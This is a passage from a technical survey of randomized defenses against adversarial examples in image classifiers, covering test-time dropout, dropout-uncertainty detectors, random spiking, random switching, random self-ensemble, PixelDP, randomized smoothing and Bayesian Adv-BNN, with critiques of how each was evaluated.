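Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, proposed defending classifiers with dropout at test time. They applied it to one fully connected layer near the output (200 units for MNIST, 256 for CIFAR-10) and ran the network once per image.

The test-time rate r′ can differ from the training rate r. The designers first choose r, between 0.3 and 0.7, to maximize clean accuracy. They then raise r′ from zero in small steps until clean accuracy has dropped by the most they will accept. This stopping rule uses only clean accuracy, so the attack doesn't affect their choice of r′, although they measure its success at every step and present the procedure as a game in which the defender responds to the attacker's strategy.

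Their main test was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong label t:

minimize ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ), where ℓ(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Z stands for the network's class scores before it converts them to probabilities, c balances the two goals, and κ sets the margin by which the target class must outscore the others. On MNIST, with r = 0.3 and r′ = 0.5, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 13.89%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points. On CIFAR-10, with both rates at 0.7, the success rate fell to 43.33% with 77% clean accuracy. The designers' version of activation pruning left it at 77.78% with similar clean accuracy.

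These figures are better evidence about the attack than about the defense. The attack has no bound on the size of the change, so a success rate of 13.89% means that the search failed. Athalye and colleagues listed this kind of failure as a warning sign of gradient masking.

The attack was limited in two ways. The attacker knew the dropout rates and computed gradients on randomly sampled sub-networks, but Wang and colleagues do not describe averaging over draws. The attack also favors the smallest change that works, and a change that barely fools one sub-network can easily fail on the next. On MNIST, a test-time dropout rate of only 0.1 cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 24.66%. The sample may also have been small, since the CIFAR-10 success rates quoted above are whole multiples of 1/90, which would fit ten images with nine target classes each.

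The designers attributed the effect to the variance of the gradients. They sampled 50 gradients at each of five pixel values and found that the spread increased with r′ and was much smaller with pruning. This variance explains why their attack performed poorly, but an attacker can reduce it by averaging gradients.

One of their tests separates the effect of training with dropout from the effect of keeping it on at test time. On CIFAR-10, the one-step fast gradient sign method reached its target label 32.48% of the time against a network with no dropout at all. Training with dropout and then switching it off reduced this to 15.87%, and leaving it on at a rate of 0.3 reduced it to 13.89%, so most of the gain came from training. This gain did not carry over to the stronger attack on MNIST, which always succeeded against a dropout-trained network with dropout off.

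Wang and colleagues retested dropout a year later, at rates of up to 0.7 in the same part of the network. Every targeted PGD attack with a bound of ε = 8/255 succeeded. PGD uses the whole bound instead of searching for the smallest change, so its examples are less likely to depend on a particular mask.

### Training that makes the masks agree

Dhillon and colleagues had already compared dropout with pruning. They applied dropout after every nonlinear layer, a much heavier use of it, and attacked both defenses with one step along a gradient averaged over noise draws, usually 100. Networks trained with dropout were about as vulnerable as the undefended network, whether dropout was on or off at test time.

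They suspected that dropout training encourages the sub-networks left by different masks to compute similar functions. This similarity makes dropout useful for accuracy, because the prediction should not depend on any particular unit. But if the sub-networks agree on clean images for similar reasons, a change that fools one is likely to fool the others, and their gradients share a direction that an attacker can find by averaging them.

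This cannot be the whole explanation. Dhillon and colleagues also added dropout to a network trained without it, so it had not been trained to give similar outputs under different masks. At low dropout rates, this network performed like the undefended one against small changes and lost accuracy quickly against larger ones. The masked versions of the network still shared one set of weights, which may be enough to give them common weaknesses.

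### Detecting adversarial examples from disagreement

Dropout can also serve as an alarm. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reasoned that adversarial examples lie away from the images a network has learned from, where its sub-networks should disagree. They ran each image through T = 50 random masks and computed

U(x) = (1/T) · Σ ‖f(x; zᵢ)‖² − ‖(1/T) · Σ f(x; zᵢ)‖²

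f gives the class probabilities, and ‖·‖² is the sum of their squares. U is the variance of each class probability across masks, summed over the classes. It is 0 if every run gives the same probabilities, and 0.5 if half the runs give one class probability 1 and the other half give a different class probability 1. The detector flags an image when U exceeds a threshold.

Their full detector combined U with a measure of how densely training images of the predicted class surround the image in the last hidden layer. Its area under the ROC curve was 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 92.6% on MNIST. This area is the chance that the detector ranks a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random harmless image.

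In their results, an iterative attack that stopped as soon as the label changed raised U on 83.4% of CIFAR-10 images. When the same attack continued well past that point, U rose on only 4.0% of them, because the extra steps had moved the images to where the dropout masks agreed on the wrong label. The density measure caught most of these images, but U alone would have missed them, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

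Two other early papers supported using dropout uncertainty to detect adversarial examples. In *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, Li and Gal (2017) averaged ten dropout runs and found that uncertainty separated adversarial images from test images, but cautioned that the problem needed much more research. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) found further evidence for the approach, but also gaps where dropout underestimated uncertainty.

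### The attack on the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt the dropout detector with 30 runs per image and tested it on its own. With a threshold of 0.02 on MNIST, it caught 96% of examples from two weak attacks and flagged fewer than 1% of harmless images. This threshold is strict, since U reaches 0.064 if just one of the 30 runs confidently predicts a different class from the rest. The detector also caught 75% of standard Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack was not designed to evade it.

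Carlini and Wagner's first adapted attack treated "adversarial" as an extra class, whose score rose with U, and tried to avoid that class. The detector still caught 60% of the examples. They attributed the failure to a mismatch of scales. No single value of c worked well because U depends on probabilities, while the rest of the objective depends on raw scores.

Their second attack left U out of the objective. They sampled K masks, treated each as a fixed network with scores Zⱼ, and added up the losses:

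ℓ′(x′) = Σ ℓ(Zⱼ(x′)), for j = 1 to K

If all K networks choose the target class, other masks will probably choose it too, so the predictions agree and U stays low. This applies the averaging idea behind EOT to a fixed set of draws. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, but the paper does not report K.

The attack needed larger changes to fool the defended network. Carlini and Wagner measured distortion as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. On MNIST, distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people would notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose fivefold to 1.1, which is still imperceptible. A distortion of 1.1 spread evenly over the image changes each color value by about five levels out of 255, compared with about one level for the undefended network.

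They called this the only one of ten detectors they had not completely broken, and randomization the most promising direction for future work. The attacker doesn't know which mask the defender will draw, so a white-box attack becomes almost as hard as a transfer attack on an unseen network. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of defenses that clean images with a generative model, similarly argues that an attacker using EOT optimizes over one set of random draws and faces another at test time, so some mismatch remains however good the average is.

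Later evidence is less favorable to the detector. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) tested Monte Carlo dropout and other methods that treat a network's weights as uncertain on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Simple PGD attacks defeated both classification and detection. Detection failed even when the attack aimed only to change the label, much as Feinman and colleagues' longer attack had suggested. Feng and colleagues also re-examined Smith and Gal's evidence and concluded that it did not convincingly show robustness.

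Their attack on stochastic classifiers maximizes the loss of the averaged prediction, L(E[f(x′; z)], y), whereas averaging gradients maximizes the average loss, E[L(f(x′; z), y)]. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.01 under one mask and 0.6 under another. Maximizing the average loss would still push the 0.01 lower, although that barely affects the averaged prediction. Maximizing the loss of the averaged prediction would mostly lower the 0.6, where the classifier is still right.

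Researchers still propose using dropout uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports that uncertainty rose from 0.278 to 0.555 as the bound on a one-step attack grew from 0.001 to 0.05. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that uncertainty rose sharply when a face-attribute classifier was attacked, and recommends using it to flag inputs in deployment. Neither result shows that this would work against an attacker who makes the predictions agree across dropout masks.

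### Random spiking

In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Ge, Chau and colleagues (2018) replaced dropout's zeros with random values. After the first convolutional layer, each unit's output has a 20% chance of being replaced by a number drawn uniformly between the layer's smallest and largest values. No gradient flows back through a replaced unit. They placed the noise early because placing it later lowered accuracy, which they attributed partly to having fewer layers left to absorb it. They trained with the noise and averaged ten noisy runs for each prediction.

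They measured how much distortion a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack needed, first to fool one network and then to fool eight separately trained networks with the same change. On CIFAR-10, the averages were:

| Defense | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Dropout | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Random spiking | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dropout, trained with adversarial examples | 0.18 | 0.29 |
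| Random spiking, trained with adversarial examples | 0.39 | 0.64 |

Dropout barely increased the distortion, while spiking nearly doubled it. The changes were still tiny in absolute terms, since 0.32 is about 1.5 pixel levels per value. On MNIST, spiking alone did not help one network against the attack, with an average distortion of 2.06 compared with 2.12 for no defense.

Ge and colleagues compare their eight-network attack to EOT, but their attack averages over differences between training runs, and they don't describe averaging over the spikes within one network. A white-box attacker has the target's weights and so needs to average only over the spikes. That should take little compute, because each unit has only a one-in-five chance of being replaced each time the network runs, and ten draws would almost certainly include a usable gradient through every unit.

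Some of the gain probably comes from training. Networks trained with spiking kept their original prediction on more than 80% of CIFAR-10 images after the addition of Gaussian noise with a total size of 2.5, compared with 70% or fewer for the other defenses. The distortion figures don't separate this greater stability under noise from the effect of spikes at test time.

### Hierarchical random switching

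The researchers who developed defensive dropout introduced hierarchical random switching in 2019. It divides a network into blocks and gives each block several parallel channels, which have the same structure but different weights. On every run, a switch picks one channel per block at random. Two blocks with 30 channels each provide 900 possible paths from 60 trained channels.

Wang and colleagues train the blocks from the input upward:

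1. Train a separate full network for each channel of the first block, each from its own random starting weights.
2. Keep the first-block channels and freeze their weights.
3. Train each channel of the second block, with new layers above it, while the first block switches at random.
4. Freeze those channels too, and continue upward until every block is complete.

Each path is therefore a working classifier, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most 0.48 points from 79.17%. The defense also has no noise-free network that an attacker could use as a substitute. The designers computed attacks on a single fixed path, but these were less effective than attacks computed on the switching network itself.

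At ε = 8/255, targeted PGD succeeded 51.1% of the time, and a variant with the Carlini–Wagner loss 54.5%. Both figures count only attacks that made the model predict the target label, so robust accuracy could be lower than these rates imply. As with pruning, EOT with ten draws per step helped the attack only slightly.

The attack's steps may have been too large to test switching well. It took 100 steps of size 0.1. If that is on the same scale as the bound of 0.031, one step carries a pixel across its entire allowed range, and clipping leaves it at whichever edge the latest gradient favors. The noise then cannot average out over many small steps. The same settings did break dropout, but dropout's gradients vary less between draws, so smaller steps would matter more against switching.

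The number of paths is also finite, so an attacker can compute the exact average gradient instead of estimating it. This takes 100 gradients per step for two blocks of ten channels, and 900 for the largest version. In a separate test with five channels per block, the Carlini–Wagner variant succeeded 85.5% of the time against one block (5 paths), 81.2% against two (25 paths) and 65.9% against three (125 paths). Success may have fallen because fewer perturbations can fool all the paths as their number grows, or because the attack sampled too few paths. Distinguishing these explanations would require an attack that uses the exact average gradient.

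### Evidence from transformers

Nobody seems to have published a retest of defensive dropout, random spiking or hierarchical random switching in 2025 or 2026. The closest test on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches called tokens, is in *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers* (2021). The paper multiplies features by random factors shared across all tokens and compares this with dropout of the same variance. Its attack averages gradients over random draws.

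The 2025 results on vision transformers concern random image transformations. *DRIFT* reports that adaptive attacks reduced BaRT's accuracy to below 10% on DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) keeps dropout on at test time in 19 transformer models, but it measures their response to random masks, without adversarial inputs.

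## Gaussian noise layers and averaged predictions

Random self-ensemble adds Gaussian noise to the input of every convolutional layer of an image classifier, during both training and testing, and averages the predictions over many noise draws. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) reported that it kept 86% accuracy under an attack that reduced an undefended network to 9%. In later tests with projected gradient descent (PGD), which allowed much larger changes to the image, its accuracy was between about 31% and 46%. PixelDP, a defense from 2018, also adds noise to a layer, but in an amount chosen to make it provable that no image change below a certain size alters the prediction.

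### How random self-ensemble works

A noise layer before each convolutional layer turns its input h into h + σz, with a fresh z on every run. The noise is stronger on the image than before later layers. For VGG16, a 16-layer classifier, the 2017 version of the paper uses σ = 0.4 on the image and 0.1 before later layers, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The 2018 version recommends 0.2 and 0.1. Even σ = 0.2 equals 51 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, while the usual bound lets an attacker change a pixel by at most eight.

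Each training step draws an image and a noise vector, computes the loss with the noise in place, and updates the weights θ. Training therefore aims at

min over θ of E[ L(f(x; z), y) ]

where the average runs over both the training images and the noise. At test time, the defender uses the averaged prediction. An ensemble of 100 separately trained networks would need 100 sets of weights, but this one needs only a single set.

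Training minimizes the average loss of single noisy runs, whereas the defender uses the average of their outputs. Jensen's inequality connects the two. The loss is −log f_y, where f_y is the probability that the network gives the correct label, and −log is a convex function, so

E[ −log f_y(x; z) ] ≥ −log E[ f_y(x; z) ]

The left side is the training loss and the right side is the loss of the averaged prediction, so training lowers an upper bound on the loss we want to reduce. Suppose the correct class gets probability 0.9 on half the runs and 0.1 on the other half. The average loss is 1.20, but the loss of the averaged prediction is 0.69. The inequality also implies that if the average loss on an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), the averaged probability of the correct class exceeds one half, so the averaged prediction is right.

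Liu and colleagues add a second step that replaces the correct label on the right side with the predicted one. The inequality still holds because the predicted label has the highest mean probability. However, the new right side measures only the network's confidence, which can be high even when the prediction is wrong. The first step is enough for their purpose.

The inequality explains why the network stays accurate on clean images despite the noise. It gives no protection against an attack, because the training images are unaltered. It does cause the attacker a small difficulty, because expectation over transformation (EOT) raises the left side, which is only an upper bound, and the right side need not rise with it. The attack by Feng and colleagues on the averaged prediction avoids this difficulty by raising the right side directly.

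Training with the noise is essential. Adding it only at test time to a VGG16 trained without it gave an accuracy of about 20% without any attack, compared with 92% for the network without noise. Dhillon and colleagues had also found no benefit from adding Gaussian noise to a network trained without it. Training with noise and switching it off at test time did worse than the full method under weak attacks, which could mean that averaging helps or that the noise hindered the attack.

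In a test with image noise of 0.8 and inner noise of 0.2, averaging predictions over 50 noise draws instead of using one raised accuracy by about eight percentage points under weaker attacks. A single draw did better against attacks with an average distortion above 0.93. According to the designers, once most noisy runs are wrong, the average is wrong too, while a single run can still be right by luck. Accuracy on clean images stopped improving after about ten draws, so the defended network takes about ten times as much computation per image as an ordinary one.

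### Does the noise limit the Lipschitz constant?

The designers also argue that training with noise is equivalent to penalizing the network's Lipschitz constant. This is the smallest K for which

|L(x) − L(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of images. If K were small, no small change could raise the loss by much, and the robustness would be real instead of a product of uninformative gradients.

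Their argument starts from the second-order expansion given earlier. Let z collect the noise from all the layers. Then

L(σz) ≈ L(0) + σ · zᵀ∇L + ½σ² · zᵀHz

where H holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noise. The middle term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. In the last term, the products of different noise entries also average to zero and the squares average to one, which leaves ½σ² · tr(H). The 2017 version has the sum of the squared entries of H here, which is a mistake, and the 2018 version has the trace. The designers then read this penalty as a penalty on K.

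One obstacle is that the trace adds up signed curvatures, so a loss that curves upward in one direction and equally sharply downward in another has a trace of zero. If the loss is convex, no curvature is negative, so the trace is at least as large as the largest curvature. The loss of a deep network is not convex overall. But VGG16 uses ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, so its class scores are linear in the noise except at the kinks where a unit switches on or off. Because the loss is convex in the scores, H has no negative curvature between kinks.

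A bound on the curvature H limits how fast the gradient changes, so it bounds the Lipschitz constant of the gradient but not of the loss. For example, L(x) = 100x has no curvature, yet its Lipschitz constant is 100.

For a ReLU network, the claim can be partly rescued. Between kinks, the trace equals

tr(H) = Σ p_c · ‖∇ log p_c‖²

where p_c is the network's probability for class c and the sum runs over the classes. This is an average of squared slopes, which is close to what the designers wanted. However, the penalty fades as the network becomes confident. With two classes and a score that rises with slope a, the trace is a²p(1 − p). That is a²/4 when the network is undecided, but only about a²/10,000 when it gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999. A network can therefore have very steep scores and pay almost no penalty, so long as it is confident on its training images.

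The expansion also assumes that the noise is small. With σ = 0.2 on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the noise vector has a length of about 11, while the attacks in the paper make changes of around 1 or less. Noise of that size moves the image across many kinks, and the terms the expansion omits may matter more than those it keeps. The omitted terms may well help the defender, because noise that pushes an image over a decision boundary raises the training loss, so training favors keeping boundaries away from the training images. This argument is separate from the expansion, but like the penalty it applies only at the training images, whereas K covers every pair of inputs.

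Averaging at test time does give a Lipschitz bound, and it needs none of these assumptions. Take only the noise on the image and treat the inner noise as part of the network. Averaging over Gaussian noise blurs the network's output, and the averaged probability of any class cannot change faster than

1 / (σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ

per unit of distortion, however steep the network is. The extreme case is a network that outputs 1 on one side of a plane through the image and 0 on the other. With σ = 0.2 the limit is 2.0, so a distortion of 0.1 can shift an averaged probability by at most 0.2. If the correct class averages 0.9, it stays above one half under any change shorter than 0.2, which is roughly one pixel level per color value when spread evenly.

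The bound applies to the averaged prediction, and the designers' argument about training does not use it. Extending it to the inner noise layers requires further information about the layers before them, which may magnify a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the activations.

### Results under the Carlini–Wagner attack

The designers' main test was an untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimizes ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ, where ℓ is the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival. Attackers usually search for the best c for each image. Liu and colleagues instead fixed c and reported accuracy at several values, with a larger c making the attack stronger. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16 and 50 draws per prediction, they found these accuracies, with the value of c at the head of each column:

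| Defense | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random self-ensemble | 90.00% | 86.06% | 79.44% | 67.19% | 34.75% |
| Capped activations, trained on noisy images | 75.06% | 47.93% | 30.94% | 20.69% | 13.50% |
| Defensive distillation | 49.88% | 17.69% | 4.56% | 3.13% | 1.44% |
| Adversarial training, one-step | 27.00% | 9.81% | 4.13% | 3.69% | 1.44% |
| None | 30.38% | 8.93% | 5.06% | 3.56% | 2.19% |

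Adversarial training looks useless here because the designers used a poor form of it. They trained on one-step examples with changes of 0.1 to 0.3 per pixel, at least three times the usual bound of 0.031. The paper's 2018 version adds a comparison with multi-step adversarial training, which did slightly better than random self-ensemble but took about ten times as long to train.

The 2018 version also states that the attacker knows how the defense randomizes and changes the objective to account for it, following earlier work on attacking ensembles. Carlini and Wagner had similarly attacked the dropout detector by summing the loss over several masks.

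Fixing c is a more serious weakness. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin M and the attack only has to change the label. The attack's objective equals c · M for the unmodified image and is higher for any change with ‖δ‖² above c · M, so minimizing it rules out such a change even if it would fool the network. With c = 0.03 and a margin of 10, this excludes distortions above 0.55. Dividing all the class scores by ten would leave every prediction the same but lower the limit to 0.17. If training with noise makes the scores less extreme, as seems likely, the table overstates the defense's robustness.

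Comparing the networks at equal distortion avoids this problem. At an average distortion of 0.21, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of images against the undefended VGG16 and on about 20% against random self-ensemble. Some of that robustness may be real, because the averaging bound protects confident images up to about the same distortion. The amount depends on how many images reach an averaged probability near 0.9, which the random self-ensemble paper does not report.

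### Later tests with PGD

PGD with a bound of 8/255 can change each of the 3,072 values by up to eight levels, for a total distortion of up to 1.74. This is about eight times the distortion of 0.21 at which random self-ensemble did well, so a much lower accuracy under PGD does not contradict the earlier result.

In *Parametric Noise Injection*, Rakin, He and Fan (2018) list random self-ensemble with a ResNeXt network at 87.5% clean accuracy and 40% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained ResNet-20, widened fourfold, reached 87% clean and 46.1% under PGD. They do not say how they obtained the figures for random self-ensemble, and the two networks differ, so the six-point gap under PGD is weak evidence that adversarial training is the better defense.

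*ADV-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), which shares two authors with the random self-ensemble paper, retested that defense a year later. It proposed a network with random weights and compared it with random self-ensemble and adversarial training under PGD at a slightly larger bound, ε = 0.035. The new network scored 45.4%, which the paper describes as 14 points better than either older defense. That implies about 31% for random self-ensemble, roughly the same as the 31.1% measured for adversarial training. The attack drew new noise at every step.

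A third figure for random self-ensemble shows how much the result depends on the attack. *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports 45.8% accuracy for the defense on a ResNet-50 under PGD. But the paper's undefended network kept 36.4% under the same attack, whereas seven steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced Rakin and colleagues' undefended ResNet-20 to 0.0%. The attack in the 2020 paper must have been weak, so 45.8% is probably too high.

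Neither Rakin and colleagues nor the *ADV-BNN* paper describes averaging the gradient over several noise draws at each step, as EOT does. EOT might lower their figures further, though probably by less than it would for a defense with noisier gradients. Additive noise affects the gradient only through later nonlinear layers, so the gradient from even a single draw should point in roughly the right direction.

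The *ADV-BNN* paper also tested transfer attacks between random self-ensemble, adversarial training and its own network. Examples computed on one of the three and used against another caused 50% to 60% of the accuracy loss caused by examples computed on the target itself. This is reassuring, because a transfer attack that does more damage than the direct one is a sign of gradient masking. A harder test would compute the attack on random self-ensemble's own weights with the noise switched off, the method that exposed the weakness of activation pruning.

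*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) included random self-ensemble among eight CIFAR-10 models and measured its clean accuracy at 86.1%. Dong, Fu and colleagues found adversarially trained models the most robust across the benchmark. They also write that, to the extent that randomized defenses rely on random gradients, attacks can defeat them by averaging over those gradients.

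Even so, an accuracy of 31% to 40% is well above the near-zero accuracy of an ordinary network, and random self-ensemble reaches it without training on adversarial examples. Unless a stronger attack lowers that accuracy, training with strong noise provides much of the robustness of adversarial training with less computation.

### PixelDP and noise with a proof

Lecuyer and colleagues built PixelDP on differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database without revealing whether any one person is in it. The publisher adds enough noise that the result would be almost equally likely without that person's record. PixelDP treats a small change to an image like a change to a record, and adds enough noise that the network's output is almost equally likely with or without the change.

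Privacy researchers write the two parameters of this guarantee as ε and δ. Since those letters already have other meanings here, call them τ and β. A random computation A satisfies the guarantee for changes up to length r if, for any two images x and x′ at most r apart and any set S of possible results,

P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^τ · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + β

PixelDP gets from this definition to a statement about predictions in four steps:

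1. Bound how much the layers before the noise can stretch a change. If they turn a change of length r into one of length at most Δr, then Δ is their sensitivity. For noise on the image itself, Δ = 1.
2. Add Gaussian noise with σ = Δr · √(2 ln(1.25/β)) / τ. A standard theorem on differential privacy, valid for τ up to 1, says that the noisy values then satisfy the guarantee.
3. Let the remaining layers compute whatever they like. They receive only the noisy values, so they cannot make two images easier to tell apart than those values already do.
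4. Average the output over the noise. The inequality for probabilities carries over to the mean of any output between 0 and 1, so each class's averaged probability can rise to at most e^τ times its old value plus β.

Let p be the averaged probability of the predicted class and q that of the runner-up. A change of length up to r can lower p to no less than e^(−τ)(p − β) and raise q to no more than e^τq + β. The prediction therefore cannot change if

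p > e^(2τ) · q + (1 + e^τ) · β

Suppose p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, with τ = 0.9 and β = 0.05. The right side is then 0.78, which is less than p, so the prediction is safe. A defender who adds noise to the image needs σ = 0.28 to guarantee this for changes up to r = 0.1.

No attack can succeed within that radius, because the inequality covers every image at most r away, however the attacker finds it. The proof does not involve gradients, and the guarantee holds even against an attacker who averages over infinitely many draws or tries every possible change. However, the guarantee applies to the exact averages, which the defender has to estimate from a finite number of draws, so in practice it holds with a chosen level of confidence.

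Random self-ensemble doesn't limit the sensitivity Δ of its inner layers, so a network can reduce the effect of fixed noise by making its activations larger. PixelDP has to either keep Δ small during training or scale the noise up with it.

Rakin and colleagues list PixelDP at 87.0% clean accuracy and 25% under PGD at 8/255, and conclude that it performs poorly against attacks that bound the change to each pixel. The noise in the version they list was set for changes of length 0.1, while their attack could make changes up to 17 times as long. The low score is therefore compatible with the proof, but it shows how small the proven radius was.

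### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the same kind of noise guarantees a much larger radius. Their method, randomized smoothing, adds Gaussian noise only to the image, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most frequent class.

Let p be the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to class A. When an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The worst network for the defender is one that answers A on exactly one side of a plane, with the cloud moving directly away from that side. The share then falls to

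Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, shows that no other network with the same p can lose more. Class A keeps a majority as long as this share exceeds one half, which gives a certified radius of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.28 and p = 0.9, the values from the PixelDP example, this radius is 0.36 instead of 0.1. The increase comes entirely from a better proof, since the noise and the network are the same. No proof can give a larger radius without more information about the network, because the worst-case one-sided network changes its answer at that distance.

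The bound also holds for averaged probabilities, so it applies to random self-ensemble, whose first noise layer acts on the image. With σ = 0.2 and an averaged probability of 0.9, its certified radius would be 0.26.

### What a certificate costs

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the defender can prove that no perturbation smaller than r changes the prediction. Robust accuracy is at least as high as certified accuracy and no higher than accuracy under an attack.

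Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which makes images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and that classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images. To certify any accuracy at a radius of 3, they needed σ = 1, which gave 12% certified accuracy and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 44%. Dong and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in another certified defense that randomizes its input. It was right on 52.4% of unaltered ImageNet images, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary Inception-v3 classifier.

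These radii are small compared with those needed to cover the usual bound on each pixel. On CIFAR-10, covering every change within ε = 8/255 per pixel requires a radius of 1.74. Even if 99% of noisy copies get the right label, σ must be about 0.75, or three quarters of the range from black to white. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same bound requires a radius of 12.2 and a σ above 5, which would make the picture unrecognizable.

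Certificates also need many more runs than predictions do. Ten runs were enough for random self-ensemble's accuracy, but they would prove almost nothing about its robustness. If the defender wants 99.9% confidence and every noisy copy gets the same label, ten copies show only that p is at least 0.501, which gives a radius of 0.003σ. A hundred copies give 1.5σ, and 100,000 give 3.8σ.

Better classifiers have reduced the loss of accuracy. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues removed the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to clean up noisy images, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 to 71%. A change of that size, spread evenly over the picture, moves each color value by a third of one pixel level.

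## Random weights from a Bayesian network

A Bayesian neural network learns how much each of its weights should vary and draws new weights every time it runs, whereas random self-ensemble uses noise strengths set by hand for each layer. In 2018, Liu and colleagues trained such a Bayesian network on adversarial examples and called it Adv-BNN. At moderate perturbation bounds it appeared to beat ordinary adversarial training by 10 to 16 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared on the one dataset where Zimmermann retested it with averaged gradients.

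Other researchers argued that Bayesian networks resist gradient-based attacks even without adversarial training. Their theory describes an idealized limit, and their first experiments used faulty attack code.

### A distribution over weights

Ordinary training produces one set of weights w. Bayesian training starts from a prior p(w), which states how plausible each set of weights is before the network sees any data, and updates it with the training data D:

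p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

Here p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the correct training labels. The result, called the posterior, favors weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. To classify an image, the network draws several sets of weights from the posterior and averages their predictions.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a deep network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can sample from it approximately, but is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference takes less compute. It approximates the posterior with the closest member q of a simple family of distributions, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. Independence is a strong assumption, since the weights within one convolutional filter tend to be correlated.

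The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Minimizing the divergence from q to the posterior is equivalent to maximizing a quantity called the evidence lower bound:

Σ E[ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) ] − KL(q ‖ p)

The sum is over the training images, and the expectation is over weights drawn from q. The first term favors weights that classify the images correctly, and the second keeps q close to the prior.

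### How Adv-BNN trains

Adv-BNN gives each weight two learned numbers, a mean μ and a log standard deviation s, and computes the weight as

w = μ + exp(s) · z

with a fresh standard Gaussian z on every run. Because z contains all the randomness, ordinary backpropagation can adjust μ and s. The network stores twice as many parameters as an ordinary one.

Liu and colleagues changed the evidence lower bound by replacing each training image with the worst image x′ᵢ within the perturbation bound:

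Σ min over x′ᵢ of E[ log p(yᵢ | x′ᵢ, w) ] − KL(q ‖ p)

This is the min-max problem of adversarial training with an average over random weights inside it. Each training step has three parts:

1. Run projected gradient descent (PGD) on the images, drawing new weights at every step of the attack.
2. Draw new weights again and classify the altered images with them.
3. Update μ and s to reduce the classification loss plus (α/N) · KL(q ‖ p), where N is the number of training images and α is between 0 and 1.

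The prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s₀. With σ = exp(s), each weight contributes

log(s₀/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2s₀²) − ½

to the KL term. This matters for the defense, because noise usually raises the classification loss and training would otherwise tend to remove it. The logarithm makes it costly to shrink σ toward zero. The μ² term makes it costly to drown out the noise with larger weights.

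The factor α is needed because the full KL term can overwhelm the classification loss. Suppose a network has 15 million weights, roughly the size of VGG16, and 50,000 training images. If every weight has mean 0 and a σ of half the prior's, the KL term is 0.32 per weight, or about 95 when summed over all weights and divided by N. Guessing at random among ten classes gives a classification loss of only 2.3. A smaller α lets the network fit the data, but it also allows the noise to shrink, making the network more like an ordinary adversarially trained one.

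The designers combined the two methods because they expected each to cover a weakness of the other. To first order, adversarial training adds a penalty to the loss:

max over δ of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε · ‖∇L(x)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This makes the loss less steep around training images, but it can still be steep around test images, and the designers hoped that random weights would help there. Random weights alone did not. They found that a Bayesian network trained on unaltered images was no more robust than an undefended one, and the two were very similar. Adversarial examples computed on either caused about 85% of the accuracy loss that the other suffered from a direct attack.

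### The reported gains

Liu and colleagues tested Adv-BNN on three datasets. STL-10 has only 5,000 labeled training images, each 96 by 96 pixels. ImageNet-143 is a subset of ImageNet with 143 classes and about 18,000 training images, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Accuracy under PGD, with fresh weights at each step, was as follows:

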